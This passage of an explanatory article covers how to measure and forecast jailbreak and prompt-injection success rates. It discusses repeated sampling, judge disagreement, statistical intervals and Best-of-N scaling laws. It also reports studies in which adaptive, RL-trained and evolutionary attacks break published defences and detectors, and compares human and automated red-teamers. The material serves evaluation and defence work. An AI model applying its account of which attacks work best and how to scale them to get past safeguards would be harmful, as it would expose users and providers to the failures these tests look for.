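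Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that at a low temperature the model always complies with 20 of the 100 prompts and never with the other 80. The success rate is then 20% with either one or 49 responses per prompt. At a higher temperature, the model complies with the first 20 prompts 90% of the time and with the other 80 prompts 2.5% of the time. One response per prompt still gives 20% on average, with 18 expected successes among the first 20 prompts and 2 among the other 80. With 49 responses per prompt, though, the attack would succeed on all of the first 20 and about 57 of the others, for a rate of about 77%.

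On the 13B model, then, a higher temperature mostly spread the risk over more prompts, which led to a much higher success rate because there were so many attempts. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the success rate for single responses also rose noticeably with temperature.

### Asking the same question again

If repeated sampling is so effective, a complicated jailbreak should at least beat sending the plain request many times. Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks do this, using the 160 prompts from the study whose "harmful" questions they had audited. That study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per prompt, but gave the plain-prompt baseline only one.

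The Microsoft-led team tried each plain prompt 50 times too, at temperature 2.0. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 83% of the prompts produced at least one successful response. The original study reported 31% for the plain prompts with one attempt and 88% for the best jailbreak, give or take 4 points. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60% on Llama 2.

The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Many of the prompts are also not very harmful, which probably raises both figures. Temperature 2.0 is unusually high, so an attacker may not be able to use it on a commercial service. Still, the result seriously weakens the case for any jailbreak whose only evidence is that 50 attempts with it beat one attempt without it. A new method should have to beat the plain prompt with an equal number of attempts. Best-of-N would be a harder baseline, because its random changes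 to the prompt work better than resending it unchanged.

### Eight attacks, three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much these choices can affect a ranking. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 goals for each model, and judged the results with a keyword search, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. The table shows the rates per goal for five of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

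| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation into a language with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Hmong, then translates the answer back into English. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack and found that 31 merely translated the request. The keyword search counts these responses as successes.

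The classifier gives translation a much higher rate than the rubric does but counts no successes for DeepInception, so no simple adjustment would convert one column into another. The judges use partly different definitions of success, which, as Mu points out, makes papers hard to compare.

#### A ranking that reversed

The number of attempts also affected the success rates. On Vicuna, according to the rubric judge, rewriting succeeded on 64% of goals and DeepInception on 32%. But rewriting ran five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception produced one response per goal. When the researchers allowed each method five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%.

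The number of responses may not be the only cause of the reversal, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points and so had fewer directions to explore. Even when the numbers of responses are equal, rewriting takes more computation because it makes extra calls to revise and check its prompts.

#### One hundred ordinary requests

Nguyen's team also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, none of the three judges had found any successes. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One researcher read the responses and, without formal criteria, estimated the rate at about 42%.

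This result, obtained at an ordinary sampling temperature, supports the earlier finding that repeating a request is a strong attack. But some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

#### Limits of the study

The study covers three small models and 50 goals, so one goal changes a model's rate by two percentage points. The researchers ran each experiment once and don't claim statistical significance. They also didn't check the rubric judge against independent labels, and it isn't entirely clear from the paper whether every judge received the same responses.

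Another weakness is that Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the results. On Vicuna, it gave this attack the maximum score on all 50 goals, which seems implausibly high. I wouldn't use the study to decide which attack is best. But the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too large for these weaknesses to explain. Readers can learn little from either number without knowing which judge produced it.

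### Finding failures without a valid rate

Many red-teamers could say that they are looking for failures and don't need a valid rate. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that their argument doesn't apply to red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof". If one of the 12 flagged responses in the example contains working malware, the team has found a real problem, no matter how representative the goals were, how many attempts the attacker needed, or how often the judge was wrong about other responses.

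The reply supports only the claim that a failure exists. To say that the new version is safer than the old one, or that one attack is more dangerous than another, the team needs rates that justify the comparison.

### What has to match

What has to match between two tests depends on the comparison. Using an identical procedure doesn't always make two attack success rates comparable, since the developer may have trained the newer model on the test prompts. Rates from different procedures can sometimes be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where the English and French tests need different prompts and perhaps different judges, but the same definition of toxic speech.

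#### Two models

For two attack success rates to be comparable, the goals, the success criterion, the number of attempts, the way attempts are combined and the layer under test should be the same. An adaptive attacker will write different prompts for each model, which is fine if its method and budget are the same. For a release decision, each model should run at the settings its users will have, but a study of training methods should use the same settings for every model.

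The tester also has to check the judge separately on each model. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

#### Two versions of one model

Testing a new model version only with old attacks can make it look more secure than it is. CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, with the strongest attack succeeding 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the upgraded model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that the testers hadn't used to develop it.

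After a fix, the team in the example should therefore replay the saved prompts to see whether the old attacks still work, then run a new search with the same budget as before to see whether the attacker can find others. The team should also compare the results goal by goal. If the fix stopped the attacks on all eight original goals but let attacks on eight others succeed, the rate would still be 4%.

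#### Two attacks

The success rates of two attacks can be compared only if both attacks had the same target, goals and success criterion, and received the same number of responses from the target. He et al. compared 11 black-box attacks in this way. On Llama-3.1-8B with five calls per goal, TAP, an attack related to PAIR that explores several rewrites at once, succeeded on 60.5% of goals and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls per goal, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Because the ranking depended on the number of calls, it is better to publish success rates for several call limits than for one.

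Researchers count calls to the target because every black-box attack makes them and anyone can count them, whereas nobody outside the provider knows how much computation a closed model uses. Providers also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious prompts. However, this count leaves out the attacker's own work, which someone paying for both models would also want to know. The method that needed the fewest target calls, an average of 3.9 per goal, often called its attacker model repeatedly before sending anything to the target.

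Both attacks should also have had equal tuning. Choosing the best of 36 configurations for a new attack while using the default for an old one gives the new attack an advantage unrelated to how well it works.

### What to disclose

Official guidance doesn't yet say much about how to report these rates. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced draft guidelines for benchmarks, with guidance on other kinds of evaluation to follow. The best practices that NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published in July explicitly leave out red-team testing. Nguyen and colleagues propose a detailed record of their own. Besides the model and serving settings, a reader needs at least the following:

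- the list of goals, how the tester chose them, and which rule a successful response would break
- the definition of success, the judge's instructions and threshold, and its error rates for each model and attack
- whether the rate counts attempts or goals, and whether it weights goals or categories equally
- the maximum number of attempts, the stopping rule, and how the software handled errors and retries
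- any step that selected one response from several, and whether the judge also guided the search
- every configuration of the attack that the tester tried, including the unsuccessful ones
- the result for the plain requests with the same number of attempts

The tester should also keep the verdict on every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough for them to recalculate the rates.

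The team in the example could report its main result in two sentences: "The judge flagged 12 of 2,000 responses (0.6%), across 8 of 200 goals (4%), with ten attempts per goal and no early stopping. Nobody has yet checked the flagged responses or sent each plain request ten times for comparison."

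## How to estimate risk beyond the attempts that were made

The example's 4% describes ten attempts at each of 200 goals. A team deciding on a release also cares about harmful requests it didn't write down and attackers who try more than ten times. A standard method can allow for chance in which goals ended up on the list. Allowing for extra attempts is harder because the estimate depends on how unevenly the target's weaknesses are spread across goals.

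### Sampling error

Suppose the team had drawn its 200 goals at random from a much larger collection. Another draw might have produced 5 flagged goals, or 12. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of such draws. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small counts. If a share *q* of *n* goals succeeded and *z* = 1.96, it runs between

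[ *q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 8 goals out of 200, this gives 2.0% to 7.7%, so the true rate could be anywhere from half the measured 4% to nearly double it.

A test with no successes still gives an upper bound on the true success rate. If that rate were *r*, the chance of finding no successes on 200 goals would be (1 − *r*)<sup>200</sup>, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1.5%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.5%. For *n* goals, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Some papers use a two-sided interval, which gives a higher limit. Zhang and colleagues report an upper bound of 3.6% for 0 successes on 100 goals, where the one-sided bound is 3.0%.

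#### Why 2,000 attempts are not 2,000 tests

Attempts at the same goal tend to have similar results. In the extreme case, a target always complies with 1% of possible requests and never with the rest. A random sample of 200 goals would include none of that 1% about 13% of the time, and making a thousand attempts per goal instead of ten wouldn't help. If the team made ten attempts at each goal and treated the 2,000 refusals as independent tests, it would calculate an upper bound of 0.15% on the share of requests that succeed. The bound should be 1.5%, because only the 200 goals were sampled independently.

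Most targets fall in between. In the example, six goals had one flag each, one had two and one had four. With that much clustering, the 2,000 attempts estimate the rate per attempt about as precisely as 940 independent attempts would.

Another way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the logged verdicts and recalculates the rate. For ASR@*N*, resampling the attempts can make the interval much too low, because it can remove a goal's only success but can't create one where the log has none. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 goals and 100 attempts at each, a supposed 95% interval contained the true rate in only 4% of datasets. Resampling whole goals, with their attempts left intact, avoids this bias.

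Repeating the whole test shows how much luck contributed. Zhang and colleagues reran one test with a new random seed on different hardware. The share of goals with a success fell from 15% to 8%, although the success rate per attempt barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%. The original run had 22 successes in 10,000 attempts, and chance largely determined whether they fell on 8 goals or 15. The example has even fewer successes, so its count of 8 flagged goals could easily change in a rerun.

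#### What the interval leaves out

These calculations apply only to goals and attacks drawn the same way as the ones tested. The team in the example wrote its own goals, so they may not represent any larger set. A new attack also changes the quantity being estimated. In CAISI's tests, the best old attack had a success rate of 11% and the best new one 81%, which no confidence interval around the 11% would have predicted. The interval in the example is also valid only if the judge's verdicts are correct, and all 8 flagged goals could be false positives.

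### Repeated attempts at one goal

Suppose each attempt at a goal has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts. When *p* is small, an attacker needs about 0.7/*p* attempts for a 50% chance of success and 3/*p* for a 95% chance.

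Ten refusals are therefore weak evidence about any single goal, since the 95% upper bound on *p* is still 26%. Some of the example's 192 unflagged goals might have a 1% chance of success per attempt and others a 0.001% chance. Ten attempts per goal can hardly distinguish the two groups, but after 1,000 attempts per goal, nearly all the goals with a 1% chance would have succeeded at least once, and almost none of the others would have.

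### Goals of unequal difficulty

Putting the average success rate into the formula usually overstates ASR@*N*. Suppose one goal has a 20% chance of success per attempt and another has no chance. The average is 10%, which would give 65% after ten attempts. The correct figure is 45%, and it can never exceed 50% however many attempts are made. Repeated successes on the easy goal raise the average without increasing the number of goals broken.

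The table shows the example under three assumptions, with the judge's labels taken as correct. Each entry is the expected share of goals with at least one success.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal has a 0.6% chance | Chances follow a Beta(0.05, 8.3) distribution | Each goal's chance equals its observed rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 45% | 12% | 4.0% |
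| 1,000 | 99.8% | 22% | 4.0% |

A Beta distribution uses two parameters, α and β, to describe how a quantity between 0 and 1 varies. Its average is α/(α + β), here 0.6%. With α as small as 0.05, most goals have almost no chance of success and a few have a much higher chance.

The flags in the example fit the Beta column much better than the uniform one. If every goal had a 0.6% chance of a flag on each attempt, about 11 goals should have exactly one flag, and the odds against any goal having four would be roughly 20,000 to 1. The Beta distribution predicts 5.5 goals with one flag, 1.6 with two and 0.9 with more, which is close to the six, one and one in the log. The last column is flawed because it assumes that a goal with no success in ten attempts can never succeed.

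But the example has too few flags to identify a single Beta distribution. Beta(0.02, 3.3) predicts 11% at 1,000 attempts, and Beta(0.15, 25) predicts 43%. Under either one, the observed flags are at least a quarter as likely as under Beta(0.05, 8.3), so neither can be ruled out.

The uniform column is correct for a different case, in which someone makes 1,000 attempts and picks a goal at random each time. The chance of at least one success is then 99.8%, because it depends only on the average success rate across goals. The assistant could therefore be almost certain to produce something harmful over 1,000 such requests, yet still resist every attempt on most goals when an attacker tries each one 1,000 times.

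The team could also measure ASR@1,000 directly. The batched L40S in the earlier example runs 7,700 attempts an hour, so 200,000 attempts would take about 26 hours. Forecasts are more useful when the target is a paid service or the number of attempts is too large to test.

### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues had fitted a power law to the results of Best-of-N, the attack that keeps trying random changes to a prompt. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out why this is puzzling. For a single goal, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which falls exponentially. Yet the share of goals that remain unbroken falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>−*b*</sup> for some constant *b*. (Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of the success rate,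 but this is nearly equal to the unbroken share when that share is small.)

The hardest goals explain the power law. After *N* attempts, most goals with *p* well above 1/*N* have been broken and most with *p* well below 1/*N* have not, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of goals with *p* below 1/*N*. If the share of goals with *p* below some small value *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>*b*</sup>, the unbroken share is proportional to *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a distribution of *p* with this shape near zero produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, no other shape does.

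For a Beta distribution, *b* equals α. With α = 0.05, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 89% of the unbroken goals still unbroken.

The theory also explains an exception in the Best-of-N data, where success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack had broken all 159 prompts within its budget, so there was no long tail of very hard prompts to slow the average.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes, the obvious way to extrapolate a power law, predicts badly. The points on the curve come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are noisier than others. The slope at small *N* may also differ from the slope at large *N*. Kazdan and colleagues got better predictions by estimating the distribution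 of *p* across goals.

They also recommend concentrating attempts on the hardest goals, since knowing whether an easy goal has a 25% or a 75% chance of success per attempt adds almost nothing to a forecast for 1,000 attempts. The clearest evidence for this comes from simulated data. In the example, following this advice would mean directing any further attempts at the 192 unflagged goals.

### SABER

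*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, a forecasting method based on the Beta distribution.

1. The tester makes *n* attempts at each goal and counts the successes, *k*.
2. Software finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. Under the model, the probability of *k* successes on a goal is

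   P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + α, *n* − *k* + β) / B(α, β),

   where B is a standard function called the beta function. This is the Beta-binomial distribution. It allows for real differences between goals as well as luck within each goal, so no successes in *n* attempts suggests a low chance but not necessarily zero.
3. For large *N*, the fitted distribution gives the scaling law

   ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × *N*<sup>−α</sup>,

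   where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.
4. The version that usually worked best replaces the constant in brackets with the measured result at *n* attempts. This "anchored" formula is

   ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>α</sup>.

With the example's figures, the anchored formula gives 1 − 0.96 × (10/1,000)<sup>0.05</sup>, or about 24%. This differs from the 22% given by the exact Beta calculation because the approximation is less accurate for as few as ten attempts. The paper's correction adds β + (α − 1)/2 to both *n* and *N*, which brings the estimate to 22%.

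The parameter α determines how quickly the success rate rises with extra attempts, so an attack that is less successful at first can overtake another. With one attempt per goal against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often than a trained suffix generator, but with 15 attempts they succeeded more often.

#### How well it predicted

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench goals, using 12 combinations of three attackers, two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each goal to establish the true curve, then used SABER to predict ASR@1,000 from a random 100 attempts per goal.

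SABER's listed errors for the 12 combinations average 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline, though the paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25. The baseline is weak because it uses each goal's observed rate, as in the last column of the table above, and so assumes that a goal with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed.

SABER's accuracy is impressive, but the test was easier than the example. The true ASR@1,000 was at least 72% in every combination and about 88% or more in ten of them, so the results don't show how well SABER predicts for a target that resists most attacks. SABER also extrapolated from 100 attempts per goal to 1,000, a factor of ten, while the example goes from 10 attempts to 1,000, a factor of 100.

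The predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test. In the worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. That combination was one of three in which the Beta distribution failed the paper's own test of fit. The errors for the other two were 0.5 and 2.3 points.

#### How uncertain a forecast is

The paper calculates a confidence interval for α and puts its two ends into the anchored formula. The resulting range leaves out the sampling error in ASR@*n*, which is considerable in the example, where the interval for ASR@10 is 2.0% to 7.7%. It also assumes that the Beta distribution is correct.

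Adding goals would help more than adding attempts at the existing ones. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. The team's ten attempts per goal may therefore be sensible, but 200 goals is a small list for forecasting.

### When forecasts go wrong

#### Goals that can't succeed

Under a Beta distribution every goal has some chance of success, so the forecast eventually approaches 100%. But if a filter blocks 30% of the goals every time, the true curve will level off at 70%. Feng and colleagues describe a version of the model that includes a fixed share of unbreakable goals, but with a small test you can hardly tell a zero chance of success from a chance of one in 10,000.

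Zhang and colleagues tried a similar extrapolation on their own results. The fitted curve gave 55.3% at 100 attempts, but they had measured 67.0%, so they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. They used a simpler fitting method than SABER's, which may have contributed to the error. Any team can compare its fitted curve with its measured results before extrapolating.

#### False positives

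False positives also accumulate with more attempts, so a forecast based on uncorrected labels partly predicts the judge's future errors. At 1,000 attempts per goal, even a judge with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly count 63% of unbroken goals as successes if its mistakes were independent.

*Escaping Alignment* shows how much the rule for counting successes can change the results. After 10,000 attempts at each of 400 prompts on a small Qwen model, one judge had flagged at least one success on every prompt. When a response counted as a success only if two judges flagged it, 39 prompts remained unbroken.

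#### Adaptive attacks

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, so they don't apply to adaptive attacks, which Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude. PAIR's chance of success can rise or fall during a search, so the true curve could be above or below the forecast. One solution is to count each complete PAIR search as one attempt and start every search from scratch. The formulas then estimate risk over a number of searches instead of a number of prompts.

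#### The hardest goals on the list

*Escaping Alignment*, from September 2026, disputes the power law. Its main experiments attacked small open models by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, instead of scrambling letters. Under a power law, the exponent *b* would stay constant as attempts increased. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose steadily from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000.

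The paper replaces the Beta distribution of *p* with one that is approximately log-normal, which has fewer extremely hard goals. The exponent then rises slowly, and the attack breaks more goals at large *N* than a Beta forecast predicts. This might be one reason SABER's predictions tended to be too low.

A finite list of goals bends the curve further. The hardest goal on the list has some chance *p*<sub>min</sub> of being broken in a single attempt. Once *N* is well above 1/*p*<sub>min</sub>, that goal is the most likely to remain unbroken, and the expected unbroken share of a list of *P* goals falls exponentially, as (1 − *p*<sub>min</sub>)<sup>*N*</sup>/*P*. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored by the more lenient judge, 1/*p*<sub>min</sub> was only about 110 attempts.

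Results from larger random samples of the 400 prompts followed the smooth curve for longer before bending, which suggests that the bend is caused by the length of the list rather than by the model. A team that extrapolated from the bent part of the curve would conclude that attacks would soon succeed on every goal, but a longer list would probably include harder goals on which they still failed.

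*Escaping Alignment* fitted its own model and the Beta model to results from up to 100 attempts, then checked both against results from up to 10,000. Across two Qwen models and three ways of labelling the responses, its own model's forecasts of the share of goals left unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, and the Beta model's by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94. These errors are compatible with SABER's small errors in percentage points, because a forecast of 4% when 2% of goals are unbroken is wrong by a factor of two but by only two points.

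### Requests that nobody has tested

Users will also send requests that aren't on any test list. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful response for each test request, then uses these estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If *F*(τ) is the share of requests whose chance of a harmful response is at most τ, the probability that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is

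1 − *F*(τ)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For example, if 99% of requests are at or below a threshold, 500 new requests have a 99.3% chance of including at least one above it. The paper tested its forecasts on 7,725 queries (25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals), using 30% of them to predict the results for the other 70%.

This calculation assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also predicts how risk grows with the number of requests, and it acknowledges that its forecasts depend on assumptions about how well the test requests represent later ones. It suggests updating the forecast with data from live use. This would reduce the problem, but the team in the example would have to release the assistant before it could collect that data.

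## What a failed test and a passed test each establish

The team has to decide on the release before any live data exists, using little more than its log of 2,000 attempted attacks. One confirmed successful attack proves that the assistant can fail, but even 2,000 refusals would not rule out that another attack would work.

### Following up a failure

The team first has to confirm that the attack succeeded. For an agent, that means checking its actions as well as its text, because an agent can cause effects that don't appear in its response (*GreyZone*, 2026).

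A person then checks each of the 12 flagged responses against its goal, and the team resends each prompt 20 times under the original settings. A prompt that fails all 20 times could still have a success rate of up to 14%, so these failures don't show that the assistant will always resist it. The original response still counts, because if it contained something harmful, a user could have received it.

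A confirmed failure doesn't show how often users would encounter the problem. If one message in 10,000 makes a harmful request and the assistant complies with 0.6% of those, it would produce about six harmful responses in every 10 million messages. An attacker who repeats a request would get harmful responses much more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates in its hardest tests don't represent average use, because OpenAI built those tests around cases that its earlier models handled badly.

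Severity has to be judged separately from the number of failures, because a rude joke adds as much to the count as a working attack tool aimed at a named victim. The team should grade the confirmed failures before discussing the rate, since a single severe one could be enough to stop the release.

The team also needs to know whether the rest of the system would have stopped the attack. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with its biological classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. The versions with full production safeguards always refused those requests, so the weakness was real but another layer of the system compensated for it.

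OpenAI sensibly fixed the model anyway, since a way around the classifiers would have exposed the weakness. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated version without classifiers refused every request in the benchmark.

That retest shows the fix worked on the benchmark's requests. To find out whether a fix works beyond those requests, a team should first rerun each old prompt enough times to notice a change. If a prompt used to work one time in five, it takes 14 refusals in a row to make luck an unlikely explanation. The team should then try paraphrases and translations, run a fresh search with the original budget, and check that the assistant still answers legitimate requests. OpenAI followed part of this procedure with GPT-6 Astra by replaying jailbreaks from earlier test periods and then running new rounds with its latest automated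 attackers.

### A pass is a conditional claim

Suppose instead that the judge had flagged nothing. The team could accurately write: "This attacker made ten attempts at each of these 200 goals against this version of the assistant at these settings, and this judge flagged none of the responses." Writing only that the assistant resists jailbreaks would leave out all of those conditions.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) illustrates how much the conditions matter. The researchers rewrote techniques from several well-known papers on attacking AI agents as fixed templates and tried them on models that were current in the first half of 2026. None of the 40 attempts succeeded, whereas one of the original papers had reported a 98% success rate on GPT-4o, an older model.

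The result is good evidence that attack success rates measured on old models don't carry over to new ones, but much weaker evidence that the new models are secure. Forty failures are compatible with a true success rate of about 7%, and the 98% came from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which a handwritten template can only imitate. The researchers found that a practitioner using such templates would measure a success rate close to zero. They did not test the original training method against the newer models.

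### Twelve defences that had passed

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection to check how much a pass of this kind establishes (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using stored attack prompts or general-purpose searches with small budgets. The new attacks were adaptive, meaning the researchers adjusted them to each defence, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

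The defences fall into four groups:

- Three add text to the prompt, for example by marking which parts come from an untrusted source or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four put a separate detector around the model.
- Two rely on a secret. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON concludes that an injected instruction caused them.

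The researchers used three automated methods. The first was GCG, the gradient search. The second trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, in sessions of five attempts, and gave it the section of the original paper explaining the defence. The third was an evolutionary search that could send up to 800 queries per scenario. In this search, a language model rewrote earlier attacks, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the software kept a varied collection of the best attacks.

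The table shows the search's results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle tasks such as email and travel bookings. "Stored" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack template. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with the defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini tasks completed |
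|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
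| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The row for no defence is perhaps the most useful for reading a passed test. Without a defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the stored attack in every scenario, but the search then succeeded in three-quarters of them, typically after about 58 queries. A team that tested any of these defences on GPT-5 Mini with the stored attack would have recorded a perfect score and might have credited the defence with it.

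The choice of model can mislead in a similar way. Nasr and colleagues mention a stored-attack rate of 1% with Spotlighting, but that figure came from a model already trained to resist injections, whose rate was 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, even the stored attack would have shown that Spotlighting did almost nothing.

Defences outside the table did no better. Stored attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded on every HarmBench goal against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ, both of which are also training methods. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

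#### How far the result goes

The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, so judge errors don't explain these rates. They had reason to check, because in one case the attacker trained by reinforcement learning had raised its score by repeating a string many times, without meaningfully defeating the defence.

The study deliberately favoured the attacker, providing plenty of computation and, for attacks on detectors, the detector's confidence score. It was designed to test whether each defence could be broken, and it provides less evidence of how hard that was. PIGuard raised the typical number of queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46 and blocked the attack completely in 29% of scenarios. That could matter against a service that suspends suspicious accounts. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, so few companies would want it in that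 form.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences which only change the prompt offer no improvement over an undefended model. But in their own table, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is a large gap even though results vary a lot between runs. They also left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack can't work against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Those systems suit fewer tasks, but they are an exception to any claim that every defence fails.

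The study does establish that a low success rate for stored attacks is poor evidence about adaptive ones. Even if the team's attacker had been as good as the study's, its ten attempts per goal would have been fewer than the typical number of queries in every row of the table.

### People and automated attackers

The same researchers held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked agents for $20,000 in prizes. The 40 challenges covered ten models and five defences. Contestants wrote text that the software inserted into something the agent would read, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one in each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep working after their first success.

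According to Nasr and colleagues, contestants beat every challenge. (Their tables do list success rates of 0.0% in a few cases. They may have rounded down very small rates, or used the contest's stricter rule, under which the agent also had to finish the user's task.)

Most entries failed, and the share that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of entries succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model weaker. Contestants who had found a working attack kept submitting shorter versions of it, so the success rate depends on how many more entries they chose to submit.

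At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people because it compares up to several hundred contestants with a single run of the search. If 200 people each had a 3% chance of succeeding in a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.8%. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one did slightly better than the search, at 75%, and two did worse.

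#### The 2026 evidence

Automated attackers have improved since then. GPT-Red, which Nasr also worked on, and Anthropic's Anvil both did better than human testers in 2026 comparisons. Dheekonda and colleagues, whose company sells automated red-teaming, cite a 2025 study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose their own approach, the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate, which could explain part of the gap.

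In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in 100% of the shared scenarios, where a scenario counted as a success if anyone broke it. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-Red instead used people's average success rate, which was only 13%. A large group can break every scenario even when its average success rate is low. The group's result is usually the relevant one for a defender, because one person can publish a working attack for everyone else to copy.

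Automation now seems better for searching a scenario that someone has already specified. People are still useful for thinking of scenarios, and companies still pay for their work. Although Anthropic has Anvil, it was among the sponsors of the $300,000 contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, opened in October 2026. Microsoft has set up an alliance with universities and regional experts, which *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents as a way to identify emerging risks.

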